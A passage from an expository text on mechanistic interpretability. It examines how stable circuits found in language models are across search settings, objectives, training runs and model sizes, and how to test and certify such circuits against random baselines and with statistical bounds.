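Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of analysis settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model and found quite different circuits. On the task with years, one combination gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, and had errors of 19% and 20%. Because they performed about equally well, they are better evidence that circuits are not unique than the overlaps alone.

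On the task with Mary and John, the seven circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, and each disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Their differences are better evidence about the settings than about the model.

Some settings have no scientific meaning. ACDC, a widely used search, tests edges one at a time and deletes each edge whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it tested attention heads within a layer. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, of which 174 appeared in every run. In the OR model, too, such a search deletes whichever component it tests first.

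The overlap between circuits also depends on the search objective. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another search method, and found overlaps as low as 0.064 when they required only that the circuit give the right name. When they required it to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap was 0.340. Fewer circuits can satisfy a stricter requirement, much as adding interventions leaves fewer possible circuits in the OR model.

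Finally, corrupting the prompt in different ways can test different aspects of the model's behavior. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the input vectors in GPT-2 small and found that the circuit changed with the amount of noise. The relative variation in overlap peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2. A circuit found at one amplitude may therefore describe how the model responds to noise of that size.

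### Stability across models and training runs

Researchers can't compare edges directly across models, because head 9 in layer 9 of one model need not correspond to head 9 in layer 9 of another, so they have to compare what the components do. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training and across model sizes in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the algorithm stayed broadly the same while the components that carried it out changed.

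Models from different training runs can also organise the same computation differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on the same artificial task, changing only the random seed. The task had two rules, and a token at the start of the prompt indicated which one to use. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablations showed that one rule depended on attention heads and the other on MLPs, but ablations did not show this separation in the seventh. A claim about a circuit in one model could therefore be wrong for a model from another training run, even when both get the right answers.

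### Many circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can differ in their edges and still be variants of one mechanism. They agree with Chen and colleagues that a single discovered circuit shouldn't count as the only one, but the two groups differ in how much structure they find behind the variation. Niu is an author of both papers.

The main experiment used a copying task, in which the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". The team divided words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC three times per condition in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

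Most of the variation between circuits had nothing to do with frequency, although the circuits initially seemed to specialise by it. In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band had an overlap of 0.385, only slightly higher than the average of 0.366 for circuits from different bands.

The team then tested whether the edges found in only one condition were specialised for it. They started from the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. Specialised edges should help mostly with their own condition. In the largest model, the added edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and by an average of 0.733 on the others. The ratio of the second gain to the first, called transfer efficiency, was 97%. It was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%.

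In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all the accuracy of the full circuits. This suggests that the circuits share a core and that their other edges are interchangeable. Heads that attend to the previous token, which are part of the standard copying mechanism, were over-represented among the heads common to all conditions.

The level of detail affects how stable and faithful a circuit appears. Researchers can test a circuit by keeping only its selected edges, or by keeping every outgoing edge of each component that has at least one selected edge. In the largest model, the edges common to all conditions scored 0.85 higher on the second test than on the first, on a scale from 0 to 1. Evidence can therefore support a claim about a circuit's components without supporting one about its particular connections.

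Good transfer in these experiments is weak evidence for "one mechanism" because it shows that circuits produce the same outputs, which different mechanisms can also do. In the OR model, $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ would transfer perfectly to each other's inputs, yet they are different pathways. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that most of their results can't distinguish several descriptions of one mechanism from real redundancy in the model. Targeted ablation of several of the circuits would be a better test.

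A second experiment patched the residual stream at the last token between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, with almost no difference between same-band and cross-band pairs. But the team patched at the layer where patching worked best, usually near the end of the model. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the patch reveals little about how earlier layers computed it.

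The small transformers with two rules served as a check that the method can detect separate mechanisms. In the six models that passed the ablation test, transfer efficiency between the rules was about zero. However, the two rules require different answers, so a circuit for one rule should fail on the other. The check doesn't show that the method would work in the difficult case, where two mechanisms give the same answer.

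On subject–verb agreement, circuits also transferred well between frequency bands, with efficiencies of 94% to 99%. The reply is therefore convincing evidence that different edges are not enough to show that a model processes rare and common words by different mechanisms. It doesn't extend to Chen and colleagues' sheaves, which had much lower overlaps and came from a search designed to avoid shared edges. Nobody has yet tested those sheaves for a common computation in the same way.

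### Tests against random circuits

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues introduced formal hypothesis tests for circuits, including comparisons with random circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a general procedure that works for such comparisons.

1. Score the proposed circuit, for example by its faithfulness. Call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Draw $B$ random alternatives and score each one in the same way.
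3. Count how many score at least as well as the proposed circuit, and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T_{\text{random}} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

If none of 100 random circuits does as well as the proposed circuit, $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01. Such a result would be unlikely if the proposed circuit were also a random draw.

All 75 of Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits outperformed 100 random circuits of the same size. These included 15 different circuits for each model, so outperforming random circuits can't show that a circuit is unique. The random circuits, like those in Cheng and colleagues' steering experiments, are also easy to outperform. Random circuits that preserve connectivity would be a stricter comparison.

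A different comparison randomises the model instead of the circuit. The researcher repeats the entire analysis on copies of the model with random weights, to see how good an explanation the method produces when the model has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with probes that classify the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies. The same comparison can be applied to circuits, although rerunning a circuit search 100 times takes a lot of compute.

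Selected components can also have a larger effect than random ones without carrying information about the particular prompt. In a separate experiment on questions about capital cities, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to zero and reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with their values from other questions also had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and nothing in the test suggested that they carried information about the particular question. Replacing values with those from related prompts is therefore a useful control alongside testing random components.

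### Certificates and proofs

A faithfulness score describes the prompts and interventions that a researcher happened to test. A certificate adds a lower bound on how well the circuit would do on others drawn in the same way. Let $F$ be the circuit's interventional fidelity, meaning the probability that it agrees with the model on a random intervention, and let $\hat F$ be the agreement observed in $n$ independent trials. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

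$$F \ge \hat F - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 95% agreement in 1,000 trials and $\delta = 0.05$, the true fidelity is at least 91.1%. The researcher must choose the circuit before drawing the trials. If they picked the best of 1,000 candidates using the same trials, $1/\delta$ would become $1000/\delta$, and the bound would fall to about 88%.

The bound applies only to the interventions the sampling covers. A circuit could meet the bound and still fail on every prompt of a rare type, or on an intervention the researcher never included. The bound also doesn't rule out other circuits with equally good certificates.

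Proofs can remove the uncertainty that comes from sampling. On a small scale, Yavuz's exhaustive test did this by measuring all 4,096 subsets, which showed which were minimal for a given prompt, apart from small numerical errors. Testing every case is infeasible for GPT-2 small, where the number of possible edge sets has almost 10,000 digits. Formal verification can avoid listing cases by calculating bounds on a network's output over a whole range of inputs or patched values. If the bounds are tight enough, they prove that a circuit agrees with the model throughout that range. As networks grow, the calculations become harder and the bounds usually become looser.

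Even a proof that a circuit is faithful and as small as possible does not show that it is unique. In the OR model, one can prove that $\{A\}$ is faithful and that no smaller circuit is, and the same proof works for $\{B\}$.

### What a claim of stability should report

Researchers who claim that a circuit is stable should state which of the four kinds of stability they tested and what they held fixed. They should also report the following.

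- The level of description: particular edges, whole components, or an algorithm.
- The number of repeated searches, the distribution of overlaps, the circuit sizes, and the overlap expected by chance.
- The faithfulness of every circuit in the comparison, since agreement or disagreement between poor circuits means little.
- How often each edge appeared. Keeping the edges that most runs select is a simple way to find the stable part, and Bayat Makou and colleagues found that it raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points.
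- Whether the researcher searched for alternatives, and which ones remain.

A reasonable claim for the copying task is that, in four Pythia models, the edges selected in at least three of five word-frequency conditions recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The search method and the form of the prompt stayed the same across conditions. It is still unclear whether those edges make up one pathway or several redundant ones.
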